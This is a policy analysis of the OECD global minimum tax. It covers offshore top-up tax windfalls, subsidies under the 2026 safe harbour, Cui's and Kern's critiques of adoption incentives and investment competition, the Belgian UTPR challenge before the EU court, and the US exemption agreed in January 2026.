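Noked looks to have been too pessimistic about the offshore centres, at least so far. Guernsey adopted a domestic top-up tax in 2025. Its government at first expected about £120 million from the first three years, but in September 2026 it raised the estimate to about £250 million (£88 million for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027). The island's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, warned that receipts would probably stay high for two or three years and then decline "as business models adapt" (Guernsey Press, *Company tax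 receipts expected to far exceed early estimates*, 2026). He also told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinational companies were leaving because of the tax, and the same article reported that Jersey and Bermuda expected windfalls too (excerpted in Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026).

Bermuda and Jersey took a slightly different legal route by introducing 15% corporate income taxes on large groups. Devereux and Vella observe that the difference is small for a place that mostly holds shifted profit, because a company with hardly any staff or assets there has hardly any carve-out to lose. Bermuda's revenue from the tax has been very high because international business has been very profitable, but the head of the island's association of international companies expects lower revenue in the coming years (Fox 2026, *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns*).

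Evidence on whether companies are leaving Bermuda is mixed. *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in* (Kent, 2026) reported that the number of exempted companies, which mainly do business abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years. The count is a crude measure, because many of these companies may be too small to owe the tax. A month later, *Beyond tax* (Kent, 2026) described a growing trend of large multinationals moving their legal home to Bermuda.

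These windfalls support the claim that the floor enforces itself. Guernsey chose to tax the companies it had spent years attracting because other governments would otherwise have taxed them. The arrangement is less helpful to the countries that lost the profit. If a group shifts profit from Germany to Guernsey, the top-up tax now goes to Guernsey, and the group still saves money as long as the German rate is well above 15%.

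The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, whom Speck also quotes, argues that the minimum tax should be judged by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, rather than by havens' revenue. By both measures, a haven that collects 15% is an improvement on one that collects nothing. It is less clear whether the profits will stay in the havens. John Vella told the Financial Times that companies would want to wait and see how the rules settled, and that the longer-term effects would become clear only over the next few years.

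### Competing beneath the floor

A state that has reached the minimum rate can still pay companies to locate there. Devereux and Vella point out that if the state uses grants or qualifying refundable credits, companies can pay, on balance, less than 15% of their excess profit. The Model Rules count this support as extra income rather than as a cut in tax.

Suppose X keeps its 15% corporation tax and wants to give the group in the first example an incentive worth $100. The result depends heavily on the form of the incentive.

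| Incentive | Effective tax rate as counted | Top-up tax | Group's tax minus the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% | 0 | 150 |
| Ordinary tax credit | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | 60 | 110 |
| Untaxed grant or qualifying refundable credit | 150 ÷ 1,100 = 13.6% | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Tax credit that the 2026 safe harbour fully covers | (50 + 100) ÷ 1,000 = 15% | 0 | 50 |

The top-up tax takes back $60 of the $100 under the ordinary credit but less than $10 under the grant, so with the grant the group ends up well below the supposed floor of $90.

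Governments responded by changing their incentives. KPMG found that between 2022 and 2025 various countries turned deductions into grants, made their research credits refundable, or shortened the time companies had to wait for a refund. These changes did not necessarily make the incentives larger. A country could have been keeping an old tax break in a form that the minimum tax would not claw back.

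#### The 2026 safe harbour

The January 2026 package also protected many ordinary tax breaks. Its safe harbour for substance-based incentives lets a group count the value of a qualifying tax break as tax paid. In the last row of the table, the group pays $50 but counts $150.

To qualify, the tax break must depend on how much a company spends or on how much it physically produces in the country. It must be generally available, which excludes deals a government negotiates with a single company. It also cannot be worth more than the spending it rewards. A low rate on income from patents would normally not qualify, because it depends on how much the company earns.

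A group can normally add back no more than 5.5% of its payroll in the country or 5.5% of the depreciation on its tangible assets there, whichever is higher. For five years at a time, it may instead choose a cap of 1% of the book value of most tangible assets.

The cap is fairly generous to employers. If the group in the example has a payroll of $5,000 in X, its cap is $275. X could then offer a research credit of $150, enough to cancel the group's corporation tax, and the group would still count as paying 15%. If X's own top-up tax follows the safe harbour, the group would pay no tax on its $1,000 of profit. A company with patents but no employees or equipment in X would have a cap of zero and get no protection.

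#### Giving the money back

A state can also return its top-up revenue as grants to the companies that paid it. Suppose X has no corporation tax, collects the $90 top-up tax, and pays the group a $90 grant. The grant raises the group's excess profit to $690 and its top-up tax to $103.50. Net of the grant, the group pays X $13.50 on its original profit of $1,000.

A refund in proportion to the tax would plainly break the Model Rules' ban on related benefits. A general programme of research grants is much harder to judge, even if the country's largest multinationals pay most of the top-up tax and do most of the research. In April 2026, according to KPMG, governments were still working on guidance about which benefits count as related.

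In 2022, Noked advised Hong Kong and Singapore to spend part of the revenue on becoming more competitive in ways other than tax, and Singapore's finance minister, Lawrence Wong, raised a similar possibility that year. In Guernsey, the windfall let the government postpone a planned sales tax until 2029, and any further growth in receipts will probably go to rebuilding reserves, according to Guernsey Press' *Extra Pillar Two tax receipts to help replenish 'rainy day fund'* (2026).

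Subsidies have limits that tax cuts lack. A tax exemption for a new factory costs a government money only if the factory makes a profit, but a grant or refundable credit can cost it cash before the factory has earned anything. Rich countries can afford that early expense more easily than poor ones. KPMG also mentions state aid rules, which in the EU restrict how far governments may favour particular companies.

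### Does the tax make competition for investment worse?

In *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax*, the legal scholar Kern (2025) argues that by restricting profit shifting, the minimum tax will intensify competition for real investment. Most academic writers on the subject expected the tax to restrict profit shifting but leave competition for real investment roughly unchanged.

Suppose a group has a factory in a country with a 25% tax and, to take an extreme case, shifts its entire $1,000 profit to a haven where it has no staff or equipment. Before the minimum tax, the group paid nothing, so no other country could attract the factory by offering a lower rate. Under the minimum tax, it pays $150, because profit in the haven gets no carve-out. If it moves the factory to a country with no corporation tax, it gets the $400 carve-out there and pays $90, so moving the jobs and machines now saves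 it $60 a year.

The country that could lose the factory can cut its own tax rate in response. The cut will normally apply to other companies too, including many that would never have left. In Kern's account, profit shifting had relieved countries of this pressure. They lost revenue from the most mobile multinationals but could keep taxing everyone else.

Kern argues that whether the exchange is a good one depends on the ratio of excess profit to immobile profit. Excess profit is the profit the minimum tax applies to, and the more of it there is, the more governments gain from restricting profit shifting. Immobile profit stays where it is even when tax rates differ, and the more of it there is, the more governments lose when competition drives their rates down. Kern finds signs that immobile profit is larger, in which case the tax in its present form could do substantial harm. Kern would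 prefer to extend the minimum tax to more profit, which would reduce the advantage of moving a factory. If governments will not do that, Kern would lower the rate on the profit already covered, or let groups offset high taxes in one country against low taxes in another.

The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is uncertain, and Kern describes the evidence only as suggestive. The OECD's average statutory rate has barely moved since 2019, but this is weak evidence against a new race, because the minimum tax has applied only since 2024 and governments can compete through credits without changing their headline rates. By Kern's reasoning, the safe harbour that governments agreed six months after Kern's paper makes the problem worse, because it reduces the tax on factories and laboratories but not on profit in an empty subsidiary. In the example, the saving from moving the factory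 could rise from $60 to as much as $150.

Defenders of the tax accept much of this description but disagree with the conclusion. The legal scholars David Kamin and Rebecca Kysar have written that the tax does little to stop governments from courting industry with subsidies, but Kamin still regards it as an important advance because it curbs profit shifting. The governments that insisted on the carve-out consider a group that moves its factory to pay less tax to be doing what the rules allow.

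Devereux and Vella reply more directly that the minimum tax limits how far a state can use its tax rate to attract very profitable investments, which countries compete for hardest. A state that would once have had to cut its rate to zero can now charge 15% of excess profit, knowing that its rivals have no reason to go lower. Over the long run, small countries that would have competed away all their revenue from such companies still collect some. This reply was stronger in 2023, because it depends on governments not returning the money to companies, and the 2026 safe harbour gives governments an approved way to avoid collecting it.

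## Whether the backstop gives other states a reason to adopt

A low-tax state has good reason to collect the top-up tax itself only if another government would otherwise collect it through an IIR or a UTPR. Supporters of the minimum tax argue that once enough states have these rules, the rest will want them too. In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (2024), Wei Cui argues that most headquarters states would do better without an IIR and that the UTPR hardly changes this.

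### The argument from critical mass

In the earlier example, suppose the headquarters state, H, refuses to adopt an IIR because it wants to protect its company. If low-tax L does not collect the €60 million of top-up tax either, M and N can collect it through UTPRs. H would then have saved its company nothing and given up the revenue an IIR would have raised.

Many officials and scholars made this argument while governments were deciding what to do, and Cui collects their statements. Lily Batchelder, then the US Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, said in March 2022 that the enforcement rules would hold countries to their commitments and strongly encourage outsiders to join. The economist Kimberly Clausing, who had served on the same Treasury team, wrote that year that adopting countries could tax companies from countries that stayed out, which would push the holdouts to adopt.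 The legal scholar Ruth Mason described the rules as a kind of diabolical machinery with no exit. The economist Michael Devereux called the agreement incentive compatible, meaning that taking part would be in each country's own interest. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that a country that stayed out would "leave money on the table for other countries to collect".

All of this assumes a critical mass of adopters. According to Cui, many people believed at the start of 2024 that it already existed. At that time, the accounting firm PwC listed 25 countries with final laws.

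A single number would be misleading because the threshold differs between groups. One state with a UTPR can be enough to expose a group, so one large economy can expose many. *The Revenue Effect of a Global Effective Minimum Tax* (Fuest and Neumeier, 2022) uses the country-by-country reports of all large multinationals active in Germany. Its data for 2016 to 2019 cover 3,613 groups, only 434 of them headquartered there. The paper puts this at a third of all groups that file such reports, presumably the largest third. A German UTPR could therefore apply to more than 3,000 foreign groups even if no other state had one.

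The minimum tax can reach a group without collecting much from it. China has neither adopted the tax nor won an exemption, so its companies are a fair test. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) looked at five of the largest: Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi, BYD and the bank ICBC. All five had important subsidiaries in places with an IIR or a UTPR, such as Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Britain. But Tencent, Alibaba and ICBC told shareholders that they expected no material effect, and BYD set aside about €1.2 million, or 0.02% of its profit.

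Some of these companies may already pay enough tax. Alibaba and Tencent both reported tax above 15% of their worldwide profit, although a group with a high average rate can still owe top-up tax in one country. Koch and colleagues also found that none of the five largest destinations for Chinese investment abroad, which together receive over 70% of it, had a UTPR. So far there is little sign that China's refusal to adopt has cost its companies or its treasury much.

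### What a headquarters state gives up

Cui assumes that governments try to maximise national income, which includes the profits of a country's own companies as well as its tax revenue. When H taxes its company's foreign profit, the money moves from the company to the treasury, so national income stays the same. If L taxes that profit instead, H's national income falls.

If H adopts an IIR and starts to collect the 60, L can respond with a domestic top-up tax on H's company. L's tax applies first, so H has nothing left to collect.

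Fuest and Neumeier estimated how much money is at stake. They first applied the 15% minimum to the foreign profits of multinationals, assuming nothing else changed. They then assumed that groups would shift less profit abroad, because the minimum tax would make shifting less rewarding. In the last version, every low-tax state also raised its own tax on excess profit to 15%, so the headquarters states' IIRs collected nothing and those states gained only from reduced profit shifting.

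| Groups headquartered in | IIR alone, no change in behaviour | IIR and less profit shifting | Less profit shifting, low-tax states collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.1–6.7 | 6.2–8.1 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Other EU states | 14.3–24.1 | 21.9–27.2 | 4.4–5.0 |
| All countries except the United States | 40.3–49.0 | 55.5–66.3 | 20.7–22.8 |

The figures are gains for headquarters states in billions of euros a year. The top of each range assumes no carve-out. With the agreed carve-outs, the German gain is €5.1–5.6 billion from the IIR alone and €1.7–1.8 billion once low-tax states collect the tax. The figures for the larger areas are probably too low, because the data leave out groups that do no business in Germany. The reports contain no wage bills, so the economists estimated payroll from the number of employees and each country's GDP per person.

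Cui concludes that Germany would lose €5.1–6.7 billion a year to other countries to raise €1.7–1.9 billion from its own companies. The loss is probably somewhat smaller, because foreign states have less profit to tax if companies shift less of it abroad. Subtracting the last column from the middle one leaves about €4.5–6.2 billion. Germans would not bear all of that loss, because foreigners own shares in German companies and bear part of any tax those companies pay. Even so, Germany could easily lose more than it gains.

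Fuest, Hugger and Neumeier (2022), who produced the estimates, also noted that if low-tax states collected the tax, German multinationals would pay more in additional tax than Germany received. They still expected the reform to reduce the most blatant tax avoidance, with much of the revenue going to low-tax states.

Some of the money would go to countries that are not havens. Fuest and Neumeier found that almost half of the €505 billion of foreign profit taxed below 15% in the data was in countries where the average rate was 15% or more. Those countries can also introduce a domestic top-up tax.

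Cui expects the arrangement to be unstable. Once L has responded to H's IIR with a domestic top-up tax, the IIR collects no revenue, so H has no reason to keep it. If H repeals it, H's companies can look for places without such a tax, and L may repeal its own to keep those companies.

This unravelling requires L to act as well as H. If L charges every large group, H's companies gain nothing in L from H's repeal until L changes its law. Cui points out that L would do better to charge only groups from states with an IIR, and finds nothing in the Model Rules to forbid it. The EU, however, regards a minimum tax on foreign groups alone as discriminatory. In practice, low-tax states also charge groups that no IIR covers, such as US groups, which still owe domestic top-up taxes in Ireland and Singapore. A single headquarters state therefore seems to gain less from repeal than it does in the model.

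### Whether the UTPR changes the calculation

Suppose M and N threaten to collect the 60 through UTPRs. H could adopt an IIR to collect it first, but L could then introduce a domestic top-up tax and collect it before H. The supporters of the minimum tax are right that H's company pays the 60 whether or not H adopts an IIR. But in Cui's account, H gives up no revenue by not adopting one, because L would have taken it.

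Cui also does not think H should fear an IIR in a state, such as Luxembourg, where the group has only a holding company. Groups choose such states largely for their low taxes on foreign profit and can move a holding company fairly easily, so a state that adopts an IIR may drive away the companies it hoped to tax.

The UTPR might still give L a reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax even if no headquarters state has an IIR. Cui doubts this as well, because M can collect only from the group's business in M. If M charges too much, the group can leave M and keep its low-taxed profit in L.

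For example, a group that earns 3 in L and 2 in M would leave M rather than pay more than 2 there in tax on its profit in L. An IIR in H isn't limited in this way, because the parent in H owns the profit in both places and can't escape the tax by closing one subsidiary. M may therefore be entitled to the whole top-up tax under the formula but unable to collect all of it.

#### Three investments

Cui works through the incentives with an example in which the company has enough money for two projects that cost 100 each. The company requires a return of at least 10% and can always earn that in some other country without a UTPR. L offers a tax incentive worth 1, and M charges the company 1 under its UTPR if it accepts the incentive.

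| Return in L before the incentive | Return in M before the UTPR | If L keeps the incentive | If L withdraws it | Best choice for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | Company invests in M and elsewhere, earns 22 | Company invests in M and elsewhere, earns 22 | No difference |
| 9 | 10 | Company can invest in L and elsewhere, earns 20 | Company avoids L, earns 20 | Keep it |
| 10 | 12 | Company can invest in L and M, earns 22 | Company can still invest in L and M, earns 22 | Withdraw it and save 1 |

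In the first row, the company would earn only 21 if it invested in both L and M, because the incentive raises its return in L to 10 but the UTPR cuts its return in M to 11. It would earn more by avoiding L. M's UTPR has therefore made L's incentive ineffective, but L would also lose the investment if it withdrew the incentive, so L has no reason to change its law.

In the second row, the project in M barely meets the required return without the UTPR. With the UTPR it earns only 9, so the company can avoid M, accept the incentive in L and invest its other 100 elsewhere. M may lose an investment, and L has no reason to change its policy.

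A domestic top-up tax would withdraw the incentive, and L gains from that only in the third row. Cui replies that L should have withdrawn it anyway. The company would have earned the required 10 in L without the incentive, so L was giving away money before M did anything.

This reply is incomplete because a government usually cannot tell which investors need its incentive. Cui acknowledges in a footnote that incentives are difficult to target. Suppose half of L's investors resemble the company in the first row and half resemble the one in the third. Before M adopts the UTPR, withdrawing the incentive would save L money on the second half but drive away the first. After M adopts it, the first half stays away whether or not L keeps the incentive, so L can collect from the second half without losing more investors. The UTPR then gives L a new reason to act, provided that most of its investors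 also have profitable business in states like M that they would not abandon.

Some people describe the UTPR as a tax on the profit in L rather than on the group's business in M. Cui finds that the choice between these descriptions barely changes L's incentives in the examples, although it matters a great deal to the legal dispute over the rule.

#### Why M would adopt a UTPR

M's motives are also unclear. Cui argues that if M were maximising national income, it would already be taxing the foreign company's profit as heavily as it could without driving the company away. The UTPR gives M no new source of money and may reduce investment there, so M must have some other reason to care about low taxes elsewhere.

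Koch and colleagues suggest that fair competition is one reason to adopt a UTPR. If M has an IIR and H does not, M's own companies pay the minimum tax on their foreign profits while rivals from H may escape it. A UTPR reduces that advantage. This seems a plausible motive for European governments, which had already agreed to tax their own multinationals. But the UTPR also gives a group an incentive to move some of its staff and factories out of M, especially if the group does little business in other states that have a UTPR.

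### The exception for profit at home

Cui accepts that the UTPR can influence a headquarters state in one situation, when its company has low-taxed profit at home. Suppose the top-up tax on that profit in H is 30. If M and N charge it through UTPRs, H's national income falls, but if H introduces a domestic top-up tax, the 30 goes to H's treasury and stays in the country.

H therefore has a reason to collect the tax. Unlike L, H had no reason to do so before, because taxing its own company would not have raised national income. The threat works only if the company's business in M and N is profitable enough that the company would stay there and pay the tax.

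Fuest and Neumeier estimate that raising the tax on all low-taxed headquarters profit to 15% would bring in roughly €14–18 billion a year worldwide, excluding US groups. They treat this as an upper limit because the backstop might not reach all of that profit.

Governments largely gave up the backstop's threat to tax headquarters profit at the start, first through a temporary safe harbour for that profit and then by exempting US groups. The backstop has therefore had little chance to work where even Cui expects it to.

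### Revenue, national income and the EU

In the *Journal of Legal Analysis* version, Cui (2024) calls the global minimum tax "incentive incompatible", the opposite of Devereux's description. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that governments maximise national income, which the legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah questioned Cui about. Cui answers that the tax's supporters had themselves appealed to national self-interest, and that a government would hardly give up several billion euros of its companies' profits to collect a smaller amount in tax.

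Germany's conduct suggests that revenue may matter more than this allows. Its finance ministry commissioned revenue estimates from the ifo Institute in Munich, where Fuest and Neumeier work. In March 2022, the institute's *Germany to Earn EUR 1.6–6.2 Billion in Additional Tax Revenue* (2022) estimated that the gain would be at the bottom of the €1.6–6.2 billion range if low-tax states collected the tax themselves. By July 2023, its *OECD Reform of Corporate Taxes Brings Germany Additional Revenue* (2023) put the gain at only €1.5–1.7 billion a year. Germany still went ahead with the tax, which a government could regard as a gain if it counted only revenue, but not if it counted its companies' foreign profits in full.

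There are other ways to defend the decision. Clausing argues that other countries could always tax profits in their own territory, so the United States should not count higher foreign taxes on its companies as a loss caused by the minimum tax. Cui replies that countries were not taxing those profits before the agreement and that many raised their taxes only because of it. Another defense is that some governments may care little about their multinationals' foreign profits, but Cui finds this hard to reconcile with the long quarrel over how much other countries may tax large US companies.

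The more ambitious defence is that headquarters states accept a loss now in return for less tax competition later, which would let them raise their own rates. Cui considers the direct loss too large and the benefit too speculative, since a 15% minimum is still well below the rates in many headquarters states. The early evidence slightly favours the defenders. Koch and colleagues report that the average statutory rate in the G7, a group of large rich economies, fell from 31.5% in 2015 to 27.0% in 2021, then rose to 29.1% in 2025. They caution that governments' need for money after the pandemic may also have contributed to the rise.

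Even if the benefit is real, a headquarters state (H) can get most of it from other states' rules without adopting an IIR itself. Once low-tax states charge every large group the minimum tax, companies from H have less reason to shift profit there, whether or not H has adopted any of the rules.

EU law partly solves this problem for its members. The 2022 directive requires them to adopt both the IIR and the UTPR. A state with no more than 12 groups headquartered there could postpone both for six years, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had not adopted either by May 2026, according to Koch and colleagues. The other 22 members cannot simply repeal their rules if they raise less revenue than expected. The members agreed to the directive unanimously, so their reasons for wanting it still need explaining, but they are less free to abandon the rules than the states in Cui's model.

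### What states have adopted

Koch and colleagues counted national laws in 218 jurisdictions, most recently on 31 May 2026. Their totals are higher than those in the OECD's central record because a state can have a law in force before it completes the OECD's process.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | May 2026 | Of which in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 | 35 |
| IIR | 32 | 46 | 47 | 33 |
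| UTPR | 0 | 31 | 33 | 26 |

About 155 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and India, had none of the three rules. EU law required 22 of the 47 IIRs and 22 of the 33 UTPRs, so only 11 jurisdictions adopted the UTPR backstop without that obligation. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man adopted an IIR and a domestic top-up tax but no UTPR, which suggests that they wanted the revenue without having to police other states.

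Most of the recent additions were domestic top-up taxes. Between 2025 and May 2026, the number of states with that tax rose by eight, compared with two for the UTPR and one for the IIR. Draft laws in late 2025 followed the same pattern. *Pillar Two Tracker* (2025) records that Montenegro proposed a domestic top-up tax without either of the other rules, and that Israel began consulting on a domestic top-up tax. If a critical mass gave headquarters states a strong reason to adopt an IIR, more of them should have done so once over 40 states had one.

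Koch and colleagues also tested whether states respond to the rules of the countries that invest in them. Across 104 countries, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a country's top investor countries with an IIR was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point increase in its probability of having a domestic top-up tax. They found no similar association for the UTPR. This fits Cui's view that the IIR prompts host states to act and the UTPR does not. But the effects of the two rules are hard to separate because every jurisdiction with a UTPR also had an IIR. The result is also a correlation, which may partly reflect European countries investing in one another.

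Other parts of the record fit Cui's model less well. The number of IIRs rose from 32 to 47 in two years, although the model gives headquarters states a reason to repeal them. In early 2024, Cui listed Australia among the countries that had not pursued legislation, but it now has both a global and a domestic minimum tax, according to *Pillar Two Tracker*. Of the 22 tax havens that Koch and colleagues counted, 11 had adopted an IIR, although Cui had argued that doing so would drive holding companies away.

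Cui calls the evidence mixed at worst and suggests that Germany, Japan, Britain and the other large adopters may have adopted the tax out of commitment to a common goal, by mistake, or because particular politicians and officials wanted it. If so, the design of the rules explains much less of their success than supporters say, and governments that copied the design in another field, such as climate policy, could not count on the same result.

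The record supports a narrower version of the critical-mass argument. Once a large group of headquarters states has committed to the IIR, low-tax states have a strong reason to collect the tax themselves. Headquarters states outside that group have a much weaker reason to join, and the UTPR has not visibly strengthened it. In the EU, which has most of the backstops, the commitment rests on a directive, and a member state that ignores it can be taken to court.

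## Legal objections to the backstop and the exemption of US groups

Courts could also invalidate the backstop. Scholars have debated its legality for years, and since 2024 a US business lobby has been asking judges to strike down the EU's version. Without waiting for a ruling, the US government threatened foreign companies with higher taxes, and in January 2026 it obtained an exemption for US companies.

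### The dispute over what the backstop taxes

In the earlier example, nobody else has collected the €60 million due on profit in L, so M charges it to the group's company in M. That company does not own the one in L and may never have done business with it. The Canadian tax specialists Jinyan Li and Angelo Nikolakakis are among the critics who say M has no right to the money.

One objection is that customary international law, as critics read it, lets a state tax profit only if the state has some link to it, usually because the company that earned the profit is resident or did business there. M has no such link to profit that a company in L earned in L.

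The critics also rely on tax treaties. Under most of these, a state may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a branch or another fixed place of business on its territory. The L company has none in M. The critics conclude that M is collecting from a sister company a tax that the treaty bars it from collecting from the L company.

Defenders such as Allison Christians, Stephen Shay and Tarcísio Magalhães answer that although the amount of tax depends on events in L, M is taxing a company in M, which states have always been free to do. Tax treaties mostly limit how a state may tax foreigners and leave it largely free to tax its own residents.

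A group of law professors made a similar argument to the EU's highest court in November 2025. According to RegFollower, they compared the UTPR with several long-accepted tax rules that also depend on events abroad. These include controlled foreign company rules, under which a state taxes a parent company on the profits of its foreign subsidiaries, and anti-hybrid rules, which typically deny a deduction for a payment because the recipient's country does not tax it.

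These precedents help the defenders, but none matches the UTPR exactly. A controlled foreign company rule applies to a company that owns the low-taxed subsidiary, which makes it a good precedent for the IIR. An anti-hybrid rule normally applies to a company that made a payment. The UTPR may apply to the company in M even if it neither owns the subsidiary nor made a payment.

The OECD says governments designed both the IIR and the UTPR to be compatible with the two model tax treaties on which most actual treaties are based. That is good evidence of what the governments intended, but national courts decide what a treaty means, and governments never signed a convention to settle the question. In many countries, a company can invoke a treaty in court even if its own government promised in 2021 to accept the new rules.

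### The Belgian case

In July 2024 the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (AmFree), a US trade organisation, challenged Belgium's UTPR in the country's Constitutional Court. Four other US business groups joined it, including the Arkansas Chamber of Commerce and the Kentucky Association of Manufacturers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Business Challenge to Global Tax Sent to EU High Court* (2025).

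The Belgian judges accepted that AmFree had an interest in the case, because the tax could fall on Belgian companies that belong to US groups. But Belgium had taken the tax, and the rules for calculating and dividing it, from the EU's 2022 directive, which a national court cannot declare invalid. On 17 July 2025 the judges therefore referred the question of its validity to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

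In the *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the Belgian court asks whether the directive may make a company liable for tax on other companies' undertaxed profits "without any distinction being made according to the financial capacity" of the company that has to pay. The court lists the rights and principles this might infringe, including the right to property, equality, the freedom to conduct a business, the freedom to set up in another member state, legal certainty and fiscal territoriality, which ties a state's power to tax to its territory.

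An example illustrates the point about financial capacity. Suppose the group's company in M sells goods for €200 million, spends €195 million and makes a profit of €5 million. It owes €1.25 million in tax at M's 25% rate. M then denies the company €150 million of deductions to collect the €37.5 million M is entitled to under the UTPR. The company now owes €38.75 million, almost eight times its profit.

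The parent can send money to cover the tax bill, but the rule doesn't oblige it to. If it doesn't, the local company's creditors may suffer because of a tax that has nothing to do with the business they lent to. *Pillar Two and the EU law challenges*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains AmFree's argument that the rule can therefore endanger a company's financial stability, and so interferes with its property. AmFree also objects that nobody can work out the bill until the year is over, which leaves the company and those who deal with it uncertain.

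The law professors reply that the UTPR is a proportionate way to prevent a race to the bottom and protect the EU's internal market. They also say that AmFree has suffered no harm, because neither the directive nor the national laws apply to companies outside the EU, and that AmFree's real objections are political.

AmFree's argument about financial capacity seems stronger than its argument about territory, because it does not require the court to reject a whole group of accepted taxes. It might also do less damage to the backstop, since if the court objected only to the size of the charge, governments could cap it at some share of the local company's profit. The backstop would then raise less, and EU members would have to approve the change unanimously.

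#### What a ruling could do

The effect of a ruling against the UTPR would depend on the court's reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The reference for a preliminary ruling on the compatibility of the UTPR* explains that national tax laws do not automatically become invalid when the directive they implement does. If the UTPR violates the EU treaties or the EU's charter of rights, national courts must stop applying it, because both rank above national law. If it violates only customary international law, the result depends on how each country ranks that law against its own statutes.

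Matheson calculates that a successful challenge could leave ten jurisdictions enforcing the backstop: Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Thailand, Turkey and Britain. A large group with business in Japan or Britain would still be exposed to it. But the backstop would lose about two-thirds of the jurisdictions that enforce it, and the remaining ten might not want to continue without them.

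The Belgian court did not ask about tax treaties, so a company could still rely on them in a national court even if the directive is upheld.

The exemption for US groups could also prevent a ruling, because the EU court does not answer hypothetical questions. Wolters Kluwer suggested that a retroactive exemption might make the question in this case hypothetical. But the exemption that governments later agreed on starts only in 2026, so US groups may still owe UTPR tax for 2025. Matheson sees no sign that AmFree will withdraw the case.

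When the Belgian court referred its questions to the CJEU, Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian Constitutional Court asks preliminary questions to CJEU on validity of UTPR* predicted a decision by the end of 2026. Matheson later expected only a hearing by then, so a judgment before 2027 is unlikely. The UTPR remains in force until the CJEU decides.

A challenge to the EU's power to pass the minimum tax directive could do more harm. On 30 October 2025 the EU court dismissed a company's complaint about the directive's treatment of shipping income because the company lacked standing, according to KPMG's *EU* (2025). That left open whether the EU had the power to pass the directive. Advocate General Kokott, one of the court's independent advisers, has questioned the legal basis of an earlier directive against tax avoidance, and the minimum tax directive has the same legal basis. In Kokott's view, the EU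 may legislate on direct taxes only where this directly affects the working of the internal market, and a wish to harmonise national rules is not enough.

Matheson knows of no case against the minimum tax directive on this ground. A successful one could invalidate the whole directive, including the obligation that stops 22 member states from repealing their IIRs.

### How the United States won its exemption

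The Biden administration helped negotiate the 2021 deal, but Congress never wrote it into law. On 20 January 2025, the day of his second inauguration, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the deal had no force in the United States. He also told the Treasury to look for foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies, and to draw up possible countermeasures. The OECD still promised to keep working with Washington, according to International Tax Review's *EU court strikes out Belgian tax scheme on state aid grounds*.

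The memorandum did not by itself protect any company from foreign tax. The backstop was designed for cases where a group's headquarters state refuses to take part, so other governments could keep taxing US groups unless the United States found a way to make them stop.

It also had little time. The UTPR had just begun to apply in the EU, and the temporary safe harbour for profit in headquarters states was due to expire at the end of 2025. After that, other states could have charged US groups for low-taxed profit in the United States itself. This was a real possibility because the Model Rules treated the US research credit less favourably than similar incentives elsewhere, which had drawn complaints since the Biden years.

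The US gained leverage from section 899, which Republicans in Congress proposed in their 2025 budget bill. It would have raised US taxes on companies and investors from countries with taxes that Congress considered unfair, including the UTPR. A European government that used the backstop would therefore have put its own companies' American business at risk.

In a joint understanding announced on 28 June 2025, the G7 governments proposed a "side-by-side" solution that would exempt groups with a US parent from both the IIR and the UTPR, on the grounds that existing US law already taxed their domestic and foreign profits adequately. In return, Congress dropped section 899 from the bill.

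The G7 could not change the rules for everyone, so the wider negotiating group had to work out the details. Some EU states were still objecting in December, according to A&O Shearman, and the governments missed their year-end deadline. On 5 January 2026 all 147 members agreed to the package, as announced in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026).

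Most groups with a calendar fiscal year did not have to file returns for the UTPR's first year until 2027. Governments therefore gave up the right to apply the backstop to US groups before it had raised significant money from them. They had been willing to legislate the rule, but enforcing it against the world's largest economy would have cost them more than they could expect to collect.

The law firm Mayer Brown thinks Congress is less likely to return to retaliatory taxes if other countries put the exemption into law promptly. The threat of these taxes therefore still gives those countries a reason to do what they agreed to do.

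### What the package changed

The exemption, which does not name the United States, is open to groups headquartered in any state whose tax system passes a set of tests. The state must have had that system at the start of 2026 or apply later.

| What a state needs | US equivalent |
|---|---|
| A corporate tax rate of at least 20%, counting regional taxes | Federal rate of 21% |
| A domestic top-up tax, or a minimum tax of at least 15% on the profit that companies report in their accounts | Corporate alternative minimum tax |
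| A broad tax on resident companies' foreign profit, whether or not they bring it home | The 2025 successor to GILTI, and older rules known as Subpart F |
| Substantial safeguards against profit shifting | Part of the same foreign-profit rules |
| No material risk that large groups will pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad | Accepted by the OECD's members, disputed by critics |

A state must also give its companies credit for foreign domestic top-up taxes on the same terms as for other foreign taxes.

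Zorka Milin and Thomas Georges of the FACT Coalition, a US group that campaigns against tax havens, say in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that governments designed the tests to fit existing US law. They point out that the US tax on foreign profit excludes income from oil and gas extraction, and that the OECD text gives oil and gas income as an example of what a state may exclude. The text also accepts a minimum tax that applies only to groups with profits above a certain threshold, as the American one does.

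#### Averages instead of countries

The most important difference (last row of the table) is that the Model Rules test each group's tax rate country by country, while under the new test the OECD's members judge whether a headquarters state's groups, taken together and over time, are likely to pay an average tax rate of at least 15%.

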